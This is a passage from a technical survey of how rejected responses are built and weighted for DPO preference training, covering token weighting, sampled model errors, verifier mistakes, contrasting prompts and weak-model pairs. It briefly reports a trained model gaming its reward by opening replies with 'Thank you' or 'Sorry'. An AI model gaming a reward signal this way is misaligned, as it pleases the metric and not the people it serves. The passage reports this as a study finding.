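The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights on rejected tokens range from about 0.27 to 0.73. Every rejected token therefore gets a smaller penalty than in DPO, while the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

These weights depend on context, unlike those of AAO, a 2025 method that lowers the weight of any rejected token with a close match somewhere in the chosen response. In one of Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for data with no surrounding text, and the rejected response wraps the data in formatting marks. The opening mark gets a high weight, but the closing mark gets a low one because it only completes the pair. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is right and a high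 one where it is wrong.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 209,000 pairs from its developers' general preference data. Across 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO averaged 41.99% and DPO 41.02%. This comparison is weak because DPO ran at a fifth of GAW-PO's learning rate. When they used the same learning rate for both and varied beta, the two methods performed similarly at the larger beta values.

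DPO and GAW-PO differ when beta is small and training can move the model far from where it started. DPO performed best at a beta of 0.02, but at 0.002 the model lost nearly all its ability. GAW-PO kept improving as beta decreased and reached 47.82% at 0.002, better than DPO at any setting.

Much of this stability comes from smaller penalties in general, not from choosing the right tokens. When every rejected token got the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, the model still scored 45.73% at 0.002. Random weights gave 44.46%. The reason is visible in the margin. With a uniform weight $w$ on the rejected response, the quantity inside the loss (leaving out beta) is

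$$\Delta^+-w\,\Delta^-=w\,(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)+(1-w)\,\Delta^+$$

where $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training. At a weight of one half, half the objective is the usual gap and the other half simply rewards raising the chosen response.

Selecting the tokens added 2.09 points, mainly on code. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, GAW-PO scored 75.35% and uniform weights 62.40%, but the two scored about the same on mathematics. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, against about 40 for a training run, though the weights can be reused. None of the experiments used minimally edited pairs, so nobody has yet shown that GAW-PO helps with those.

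### Scoring whole sentences

Token weights can also come from a judge model. In *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 model scores every sentence of both responses for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted average of a sentence's five scores becomes the coefficient for all its tokens. The method then pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one and applies a DPO loss to each pair. The number of pairs equals the number of sentences in the shorter response.

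This assumes that a judge can find the fault and that the fault fits within one sentence. The selection step often removes nothing from near-miss pairs, because two responses with the same number of sentences keep all of them. Pairing sentences from different places in the text also stops shared sentences from cancelling out.

Li and colleagues report small gains from 2D-DPO over DPO. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate was 29.4% after DPO and 30.3% after 2D-DPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was 25.9% and 27.0%. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the differences could be noise. Scoring the sentences for helpfulness alone gave nearly the same win rates (29.8% and 26.7%).

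### When no token in the rejected response is wrong

All these methods have trouble with omissions. Suppose the chosen response is "These berries are not safe to eat" and the rejected one is "These berries are safe to eat". Every word of the rejected response also appears in the chosen one, so TD-DPO marks nothing as edited and halves the weight of the entire rejected response. BMC does better because it raises the weight of "not" in the chosen response, but it leaves the weight of "safe" at 1.

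Plain DPO handles this pair well. The two texts first differ after "are", where one continues with "not" and the other with "safe", so the logit of "not" gets +1 and the logit of "safe" gets −1. The word "safe" appears in both responses, but it is the wrong next word at that point. Methods that match the texts by content miss this error because they treat a word as shared even when it comes too early. GAW-PO could in principle catch it, since it evaluates each token in context.

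Leaving out a whole sentence causes the same problem on a larger scale, and a judge that scores sentences can't give a low score to a missing one. Li and colleagues note that completeness scores generally rise as a response gets longer, so they partly measure a sentence's position in the response. If a response stops too early, the token that differs is the end marker, and training should make stopping less likely at that point.

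Faults of overall structure are even harder to trace to particular tokens. An essay may have good paragraphs in a confusing order, or a solution may correctly calculate a field's area when the question asked for its perimeter. A text comparison marks whichever paragraphs it fails to align. GAW-PO divides by the largest similarity in each response, so some token always gets a weight of 0.27 or 0.73, even if no token is more responsible for the fault than the others. In the field solution, the error is the decision to calculate an area, which may take up a few words in the first sentence. Every method here still penalises, to some degree, the correct arithmetic that follows.

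## Can a model's own mistakes serve as rejected responses?

Injected errors can differ from the errors a model really makes, so many developers collect the model's own mistakes. They sample several answers to each prompt and check them, for example with a known final answer, unit tests or a verifier (a program or model that judges correctness). They then pair a wrong answer with a right one, which can be another sample or a reference solution.

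Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, built maths pairs this way with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They sampled solutions to each question, up to 100 times, until they had at least one right and one wrong. They got about 13,000 pairs from about 15,000 training questions, drawn from GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. The questions that dropped out were presumably ones the model nearly always or almost never solved.

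Errors sampled from the model tend to be hard negatives, in the sense that the model assigns them a relatively high probability. In the 17 × 24 example, the model gives a final sum of 308 with a probability of 0.08 and 908 with a probability of 0.0001. Among 16 samples, 308 appears at least once about 74% of the time, and 908 about 0.16% of the time. Replacing the first digit at random would produce the two equally often. However, DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the sampled errors are strictly on-policy only at the start of training, and the model's mistakes may change as it learns.

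### Which wrong answer should be kept?

A model often gives several different wrong answers to the same question. Some methods, such as Jin and colleagues', rank them by difficulty. A simpler rule is to keep the most common one. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this rule for a DPO baseline in *Beyond Reasoning*, a study of factual recall in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to answer trivia questions without reasoning first. For each training question, the team sampled 16 answers and used the most frequent wrong one as the rejected response and the dataset's answer as the chosen response.

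The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged here over the three models. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the correct ones. The reinforcement learning run sampled five new answers per question in each of eight passes through the data and rewarded the correct ones.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
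| SFT on the dataset's answers | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| DPO, most frequent wrong answer rejected | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |

DPO gained about one point on average and reinforcement learning about ten. On a fourth, much harder set, no method made a meaningful difference. Yang, Zang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's larger gain to the combination of fresh samples and contrast between right and wrong answers. This is plausible, because a fixed pair contains only one wrong answer. If training makes that answer less likely, another wrong answer may take its place, and only new samples would reveal it.

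The DPO run may also have been too weak. Its accuracy stayed flat even on the training questions, which SFT learned quickly. The team didn't try a different rejected response, so the experiment can't show whether the most frequent error is better than a random one.

*From Oracle to Noisy Context* tested a speech recognition model's own mistakes as rejected responses, with extra SFT as a control. The model transcribed its training recordings, and each transcript with a word error rate above 20% became a rejected response, with the true transcript as the chosen one. On test recordings, DPO lowered the error rate from 5.47% to 5.17%, while extra SFT on the true transcripts of the same recordings raised it to 6.10%. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the faulty transcripts. But the DPO update was too aggressive at full strength, so the team scaled it down to a quarter for testing.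 If they ran the extra SFT update at full strength, the comparison is biased towards DPO. In one other configuration, DPO raised the error rate slightly, from 5.62% to 5.69%.

A transcript with a fifth of its words wrong is hardly a near miss. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, try to find errors that are both likely and nearly right. They sample several solutions to each maths problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B, after SFT, and score them with a tool called MathVerifier. It compares each solution with a reference and gives six error scores:

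- drift in meaning from the reference steps
- missing or unnecessary steps
- steps in the wrong order
- contradictions between steps
- wrong formulas, with lighter penalties for arithmetic slips
- a wrong final answer

A solution's "wrongness" is a weighted sum of all six scores. A second sum, "absurdity", leaves out the formula and final-answer scores, so it measures how incoherent the argument is even if the result is right. The method keeps solutions that the model is confident in, that come close to a correct answer or a good solution, and that have either a fairly high absurdity score or a specific logical fault. Checking one solution takes about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

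The selected pairs then get different weights in the DPO loss, based on

$$w=\text{wrongness}+(1-c)+\frac{p}{100}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in the solution and $p$ is its perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text unlikely. This works against the selection rule. Mining favours confident mistakes, but for two equally wrong solutions, the weight is larger for the one the model was less sure of. Comparison with a single reference is also risky. A correct solution by another route can look as though it has missing, extra or reordered steps, and thus become a false negative.

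Lu, Zhu and Yu report that their weighted DPO gave more targeted improvements than SFT or unweighted DPO, especially on problems where the model's solutions were numerically close but logically inconsistent. They tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Finding the step where a solution goes wrong

Picking a likely wrong solution does not settle which part of it to penalise. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of part matters a great deal. They had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, used these for SFT of DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, and sampled wrong solutions from the trained models. When they paired whole wrong solutions with right ones, DPO did no better than SFT, and tuning beta didn't fully prevent it from doing worse.

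Their remedy is to cut each wrong solution at the "first pit", the step after which the model usually fails. For each question, they take eight wrong solutions, let the model continue several times from the end of each step, and check the final answers. A step's value is the estimated chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds. If a single continuation succeeds 30% of the time, the value is 0.83, so a step gets a low value only if the model can rarely recover from it. The pit is the first step with the lowest value.

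Suppose a wrong solution to 17 × 24 has the steps "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 58" and "340 + 58 = 398". If the model never reaches the right answer after writing 58, the second and third steps both have a value of zero, and the rule picks the second. The rejected response is then "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58", and the chosen response is a complete correct solution. The pair leaves out the final addition, which is correct, so DPO doesn't penalise it.

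The theory behind this uses the advantage of a step, $A_i$, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Setlur and colleagues consider ideal pairs, in which both responses share an opening and differ in the next step. They prove that DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\,e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th step of a solution sampled from the SFT model. Each step is a training example, weighted by how much it helped. At a beta of 0.1, a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a weight of 1, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0 has a weight of about 0.0001. The real pairs only approximate this, because a complete correct solution need not share its opening with the rejected response. DPO may therefore still push down some correct steps before the pit.

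This method reportedly makes the synthetic data eight times as efficient, meaning that SFT alone would have needed about eight times as many synthetic problems to reach the same error rate. SFT's error rate fell in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. On these curves, eight times the data cuts the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K, for example from 20% to 14.6%, and by about 10% on MATH. Running SFT on the model's own correct solutions was already equivalent to doubling the data. The method needs fewer problems written by expensive models, but it requires a lot of sampling from a cheap one.

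One of their comparisons does not fit well with the argument for near misses. Choosing the pairs of right and wrong solutions with the largest edit distance between them, a rule from another group, worked better than ordinary pairing, but not as well as cutting at the pit.

Whether the method helps also depends on the starting model. In a toy task of finding paths through a graph, the method helped a model whose SFT had stopped early, but not one that had largely memorised its training data. A model that has memorised its training problems makes few mistakes on them, so its samples no longer reveal its weaknesses.

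Another way to locate the error is to control where it starts. Lu, Zhou and colleagues cut a correct solution after a random step and let the model continue from there until it reaches a wrong answer, so the two responses share a correct opening. To get errors faster, they raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. They start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a high temperature from the start produced garbled text.

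Higher temperatures raise the odds of absurd errors much more than those of plausible ones. At a temperature of 1.4, the odds of 308 against 408 roughly double, but the odds of 908 rise about thirteenfold. So this method loses some of the realism that is the reason for sampling errors.

The loss applies only to the text after the shared opening, but that opening cancels in ordinary DPO anyway, so any benefit must come from the pairs. Lu, Zhou and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary right-and-wrong pairs and report better results than ordinary DPO on three versions of Mistral-7B. With the same method, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH, which was strong for an open model in 2024.

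*MDPO* (2025) combines the two ideas. It samples continuations after each step and marks a step as unreliable if their error rate is higher than after the previous step. Then it goes back one step and samples a continuation that reaches the right answer. This gives a pair with a shared opening and a realistic error in the rejected response.

However, the rule is sensitive to noise. Suppose the model succeeds half of the time both before and after a step, and the developer samples eight continuations from each point. The measured error rate will be higher after the step about 40% of the time by chance, and the method will label a harmless step as an error.

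### Constructed errors that resemble the model's own

Sampling requires a model that already gets some answers right, and it takes a lot of compute when the answers are long. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) instead constructs near misses for puzzles in the style of ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The chosen response is the correct output grid. The simplest way of making the rejected response is to change that grid directly, for instance by shifting it, thinning its shapes or adding noise. Another is to reverse part of the program that solves the puzzle. The third is to have GPT-5.4 edit the puzzle's rule so that it does something close to the opposite.

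DPO on these pairs beat SFT by an average of 2.48 points across three models and six benchmarks, but this figure uses the best kind of negative for each model and benchmark, apparently picked by test score. On the five benchmarks where all four kinds of grid change were possible, each kind gained 1.7 to 2.0 points on average. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-AGI-2, three of the four kinds lowered the score. The largest gains came from a benchmark that, judging by its scores, has only 46 puzzles, so 8.7 points is four puzzles. Without that benchmark, the average gain using the best negatives is 1.7 points.

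The best kind of negative differed between models. Yang, Li and Wang suggest that each model makes its own kinds of errors and learns most from negatives that resemble them. In one puzzle, a small Llama model left out regions it should have filled, and training with grids that had small regions removed as negatives fixed this. These results are a good argument for sampling a model's errors directly, but they didn't compare their negatives with sampled ones.

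### When the check is wrong

All the methods that sample errors depend on how they check whether a response is correct. Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. The model's solution claims that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, ignores this, and still reaches the correct answer of 5. If this solution becomes the chosen response, DPO raises the probability of the false step.

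How often right-answer solutions contain faulty steps depends on the task. Lu, Zhou and colleagues checked 87 such solutions by hand and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. Their questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses rare, and they had already removed solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies". A few bad steps can still matter when a model trains on its own output. When Setlur and colleagues added faulty steps to right-answer solutions, SFT on them made the model worse. DPO with the pit method then raised accuracy by more than 6%. They also searched right-answer solutions for low-value steps and used the text up to those steps as extra rejected responses, which lowered the error rate on MATH at every data size they tried.

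A judge can also make the opposite error and reject correct answers, which creates false negatives. Yang, Zang and colleagues compared their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, with human annotators on 100 answers sampled before reinforcement learning. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 of the 56 that people accepted. Those 11 made up a fifth of the 55 answers it rejected. The most-frequent-error rule can make this worse. If a model usually gives the right answer in a form that the judge doesn't recognise, that answer is likely to be counted as its most frequent mistake.

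If a checker wrongly rejects some correct answers, they make up a larger share of the rejected responses as the model improves. Suppose a checker catches every wrong answer but also rejects 5% of the right ones. If the model is right half of the time, about 5% of the rejected answers are actually correct. The share rises to 31% if the model is right 90% of the time, and to 71% if it is right 98% of the time. A strong model's collected "mistakes" may therefore consist largely of correct answers in an unusual format.

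Rechecking rejected answers with a second verifier helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. With a rule-based checker alone, the model scored 69.4% on a 500-question sample of MATH and 17.8% on Minerva Math. When a small verifier model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, the scores rose to 71.0% and 18.9%. A statistical correction for the remaining errors raised them to 71.7% and 21.5%. These gains are from reinforcement learning, and the effect on DPO could differ because one wrong label there reverses a whole pair.

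*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes coding experiments in which a verifier recognised most correct programs but still gave poor training rewards, so accepting more right answers isn't enough by itself. In DPO, a verifier that is too lenient puts wrong answers among the chosen responses.

### Wrong for one prompt and right for another

A label can also be correct for its prompt and still hurt the model's responses to other prompts. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in Chinese with exactly two bullet points, and the model writes a good Chinese answer with three. That answer should lose, but it would have won if the prompt had asked for three. DPO scores responses given the prompt, but all prompts share the same parameters, so making the three-bullet answer less likely for one prompt may make it less likely for others.

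Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, sampled 6,000 answers to 2,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B and looked for answers that met some but not all of a prompt's checkable requirements. They call these answers boundary failures and use each one both as a chosen response and as a rejected one.

For each ordinary pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint about what went wrong in the small model's answer, and the small model revises that answer. If the revision meets every requirement, it becomes the chosen response and the failed answer becomes the rejected one. This produced 1,443 pairs.

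For the reverse pair, Gemini describes what the failed answer achieves and writes a new prompt that the answer fits. Under this prompt, the failed answer is the chosen response and the revision is the rejected one. A separate check tests whether the prompt avoids giving away the answer, whether the failed answer is coherent, truthful, safe and complete, and whether it clearly suits the prompt better than the revision does. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

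Many mistakes would not be good answers to any honest request, so the method excludes factual, mathematical and logical errors such as "340 + 68 = 308". It suits responses with the wrong format, length, language or keywords. Wang, Lu and colleagues also applied it to software function calls, where an argument that is wrong for one request may be right for another.

The reverse pairs should also weaken the effect of spurious differences. Each text is chosen once and rejected once, so to lower the loss on both pairs, the model has to use the prompt, not just features of the text such as its tone. But only about a fifth of the ordinary pairs have a reverse partner.

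The team tested this on 146 held-out pairs of responses, each with both the original and the new prompt. They measured which response's log-probability per token had risen more since the start of training. After DPO on ordinary pairs alone, it had risen more for the better response on 99.3% of the original prompts but only 6.8% of the new ones, so the model had learned to avoid the failed answers almost regardless of the prompt. Adding the reverse pairs raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%. Duplicating 282 ordinary pairs instead left the figure for new prompts at 6.8%, and reverse prompts made by mechanically changing the violated requirement raised it only to 32.9%.

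The average margin under the new prompts was still barely above zero, so the reverse pairs mostly cancelled the unwanted push. In a separate blind check, human annotators agreed with the reversed preference on 99% of 200 new prompts, so Gemini's labels seem sound.

The effect on the model's answers is smaller. In the third turn of multilingual conversations, accuracy at following instructions was 69.5% before training, 66.1% after DPO on ordinary pairs and 70.5% after adding reverse pairs. On IFEval, adding reverse pairs raised the average score from 87.4% to 90.3% in the main run, but only from 87.8% to 88.8% across three training seeds. On another benchmark, training on ordinary pairs lengthened the average answer from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, while adding reverse pairs kept it to 2,565. When Wang, Lu and colleagues increased the number of reverse pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number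 of ordinary pairs, the model's score on that benchmark fell below its score before training.

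## Can weaker models or contrasting prompts supply the rejected response?

A verifier can sort a model's samples into right and wrong only if the prompt has an answer to check, and requests for advice or stories usually don't. For these, a developer can decide the label in advance by generating the rejected response with a weaker model, or with the same model under a worse prompt. Nobody has to judge the pair afterwards, but the label is wrong whenever the response meant to be worse turns out better.

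### One model under two prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model write both responses. They made two copies of each prompt and added a short description just before the model's reply, such as "harmless response" in one copy and "harmful response" in the other. The reply to the first copy became the chosen response and the reply to the second the rejected response. If the conversation already contained replies from the assistant, they gave those the opposite description to sharpen the contrast. Otherwise they kept the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the responses would differ mainly in the intended trait.

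They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used its scores as the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the results come from this older method and not from DPO. The model being trained was always LLaMA-7B, but the pairs were written by LLaMA-7B in one set of runs and by LLaMA-30B in another. Each of the three tasks had about 40,000 prompts.

The main comparison was with AI-labelled pairs, for which a model answers the same plain prompt twice and then picks the better answer. Human annotators compared the two trained models' outputs on 200 prompts per task, and GPT-4 compared 1,000 outputs per task. In the table below, the human scores are rescaled so that 4.5 is a tie and a higher number favours contrasting prompts, while the GPT-4 figures are the share of comparisons in which it preferred contrasting prompts.

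| Task | Humans, pairs from 7B | GPT-4, pairs from 7B | Humans, pairs from 30B | GPT-4, pairs from 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.71 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 85.4% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 78.5% | 4.76 | 35.9% |

The advantage is large at 7B and mostly gone at 30B. The labels explain much of this, as shown by another experiment that kept the responses from the contrasting prompts but had the model relabel them as a judge. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the tasks' main measures. At 30B, it preferred that model in 55% of comparisons for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for outlines. So the small model was much better at producing bad behaviour on request than at recognising it, while the larger one was about as good at both. Judges have improved a lot since 2023,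 so this advantage has probably shrunk further for any trait that a judge can recognise.

The labels are cleaner partly because the pairs are easier. Yang, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they give up examples close to the decision boundary to get more accurate labels. This may explain why their preference model did poorly on ordinary pairs. On 2,000 harmlessness pairs with human labels, the 7B version agreed with people 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance, though the version trained on AI labels agreed only 35.6% of the time.

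### Why side effects of the prompt matter

Pan and colleagues' formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss applies here, because the model writes the two responses independently. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the good and bad prompts and $\pi$ is the model that wrote the pairs, the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x^+)}{\pi(y \mid x^-)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

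A preference model that fits the pairs perfectly gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the same ratio, so PPO moves the model in the same direction. If a reply is 1.5 times as likely under the good prompt as under the bad one, then at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply its probability by a factor about 58 times larger than for a reply equally likely under both. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it favours whatever the good prompt makes more common, including things the developer did not intend.

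Yang, Klein and colleagues found that their model quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When they tried prompts that mentioned only harm, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Longer replies may be another side effect. Asked what Edison invented, the model trained on helpfulness pairs wrote about 130 words, while the baselines gave one short sentence or less. Some of the annotators' preference may be for longer answers.

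### Good answers to a different request

A model told to answer badly may do so crudely. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, got subtler rejected responses by asking for a good answer to a slightly different question. A Mixtral model first answered each instruction normally, which gave the chosen response. It then wrote a closely related instruction with a different meaning and a high-quality answer to it, which became the rejected response. If the original question were 17 × 24, the altered one might be 17 × 42, and the rejected response would be a correct derivation of 714. Because the derivation contains no errors, the fault shows only when the response is compared with the prompt.

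The team used these pairs to train a judge, starting from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments and kept one that agreed with the label, discarding the pair if none did. The kept judgments became the SFT data. On RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses, the judge's score rose from 75.4 to 83.8 after one round and to 88.3 after five. When the team made the rejected responses by asking the model for a bad answer instead, the score after one round was 80.7.

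Allowing 15 tries makes the filter lenient. Even if the judge agrees with a wrong label only 10% of the time, at least one of the 15 judgments will agree with it 79% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show how such pairs would work in DPO, which would lower the probabilities of both the misreading and the correct arithmetic for 17 × 42.

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to instructions with many requirements, such as a request for a product description of under 100 words with no adjectives and a question at the end. The model splits an instruction into three to ten constraints and deletes about 30% of them at random, but never the first, which usually defines the task. It then answers both versions, using the answer to the full instruction as the chosen response and the answer to the reduced one as the rejected response.

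The procedure removes pairs with two identical responses but doesn't otherwise check them. The rejected response may meet the deleted constraint by accident, and the chosen one may break it, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct met only 64% of the constraints on CFBench, a benchmark of such instructions. If the chosen response met a constraint 64% of the time and the rejected one met it by accident 20% of the time, the pair would be correctly ordered on that constraint 51% of the time, tied 42% of the time and reversed 7% of the time. A pair with several deleted constraints has more chances to contain a real difference.

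Even so, the pairs seem to help. With 2,000 instructions, the full method raised Llama's CFBench score from 64% to 69% or 70%. A rival method, in which the model judged its own samples, reached 65% or 66%, and using GPT-4 as the judge did no better. The full method also gives each token its own weight in the loss. As the team describes them, these weights penalise a token in the rejected response more if it fits the full instruction better than the reduced one, which seems backwards. The gains don't depend entirely on the weights, though. With two other preference losses and no weights, the score still rose to between 67% and 70%.

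Bigger changes to the instruction worked less well. Replacing constraints with their opposites, or with unrelated ones, gave 68% on CFBench, while deleting constraints gave 71% in the same comparison. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, Llama's score fell from 21.1 to 18.9 with opposite constraints and 20.5 with unrelated ones, but rose to 23.4 with deletion. Deleting half of the constraints also gave lower AlpacaEval scores than deleting fewer. GPT-4o judged all of these results, and the gaps are only a few points, but they were in the same direction for the other model the team tested.

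### Learning from two weak answers

Using a weaker model is another way to get a worse response. Lahlou and colleagues had to corrupt the digits in small models' solution steps because so many of the steps were right. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) leave such responses unchanged in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and study how much a model can learn from the average difference between two weak sources.

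They hypothesize that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does harm or at best no good, but preference training on the pair still teaches the model to write better responses than the chosen one.

A toy experiment defines quality as the number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally writes 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Average number of bold headings |
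|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT trains the model towards writing three headings. DPO trains it to prefer more headings without indicating when to stop, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a consistent difference in style between chosen and rejected responses can push a model to an extreme.

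In the next experiment, the chosen and rejected responses differed in ordinary quality. For 50,000 prompts, the chosen responses were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers, and the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter version. DPO raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, a gain that could easily be noise. The average fell to 62.7 with SFT on the model's own answers and to 63.2 with the labels reversed. In a third experiment, the team removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model about as strong as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or stronger. DPO on what remained raised the 8B model to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1, so the harm from SFT is much clearer than the benefit from DPO.

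The gains were larger when Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but no judge. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

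| Pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | many models, most of them stronger | 63.0 |

The best cheap recipe matches the expensive one, and the result carried over to another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0, against 54.8 with its developers' own pairs). But the models that wrote the chosen responses are weaker than the starting model only on average. On the competition problems in MATH, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 and Tülu-3-8B-SFT only 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after training is no evidence that a model can learn from weaker ones. The Llama pair on GSM8K is a better test, because Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, just below the starting model's 76.0. Training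 on its answers raised the starting model's score to 81.5. About a third of the best recipe's average gain also comes from AlpacaEval 2, which is sensitive to style.

At least two large open releases, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, label responses by model size, with the larger model's response as the chosen one. But in the Qwen 3 pairs that Lambert describes (32B over 0.6B), the chosen responses come from a strong model and the gap between the two models is very wide, so these pairs don't test whether weak chosen responses are enough.

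### The theory behind it

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The teachers label random points, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Where the teachers agree, the two labels cancel. Where they disagree, the student moves on average along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, the difference between the teachers' directions. The first steps help if

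$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle\theta_0^{\perp},v^{\perp}\rangle$$

where all three directions have length 1 and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to the truth, which is the part that causes errors. The left side grows with the gap between the teachers. It doesn't matter whether they are better or worse than the student. The right side is large only if the errors that set the better teacher apart from the worse one resemble the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so this is rare. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

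But the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the errors of all three are unrelated, the student in this example can reach about 80.2% at best, and would fall to about 57%, below both teachers, if it kept training indefinitely. Two teachers that share many errors would do better, because shared errors cancel in $v$. That could be one reason two sizes of the same model make a good pair, but this is a guess.

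### When is the label reliable?

When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, it agreed with the size label 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, about the same as the 63.4 with size labels.

Many of the rejected responses must nevertheless be correct. Qwen 3B solves 77.7% of GSM8K problems and Qwen 1.5B solves 66.2%. If their errors were independent, both answers would be right in 51% of pairs, only the chosen one in 26% and only the rejected one in 15%. Two-thirds of the rejected answers would be false negatives. Training can still work because it acts on averages. The ratio in the formula is 0.777/0.662, or 1.17, for right answers and 0.223/0.338, or 0.66, for wrong ones, so right answers still gain on wrong ones. The better source only has to be right more often, which is a much weaker requirement than having every pair correctly labelled.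 But a developer can't tell whether the dataset is sound by inspecting a few pairs.

The larger model in a pair can be worse on some traits. Qwen 3B is easier to talk into harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, averaging 57.6 on three tests of resistance to such attempts, compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. After training on this pair, Tülu's score on these tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that, for this trait, the labels favored the worse responses. That can't be the only cause, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, whose larger model is more resistant. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which all the datasets share, are partly responsible.

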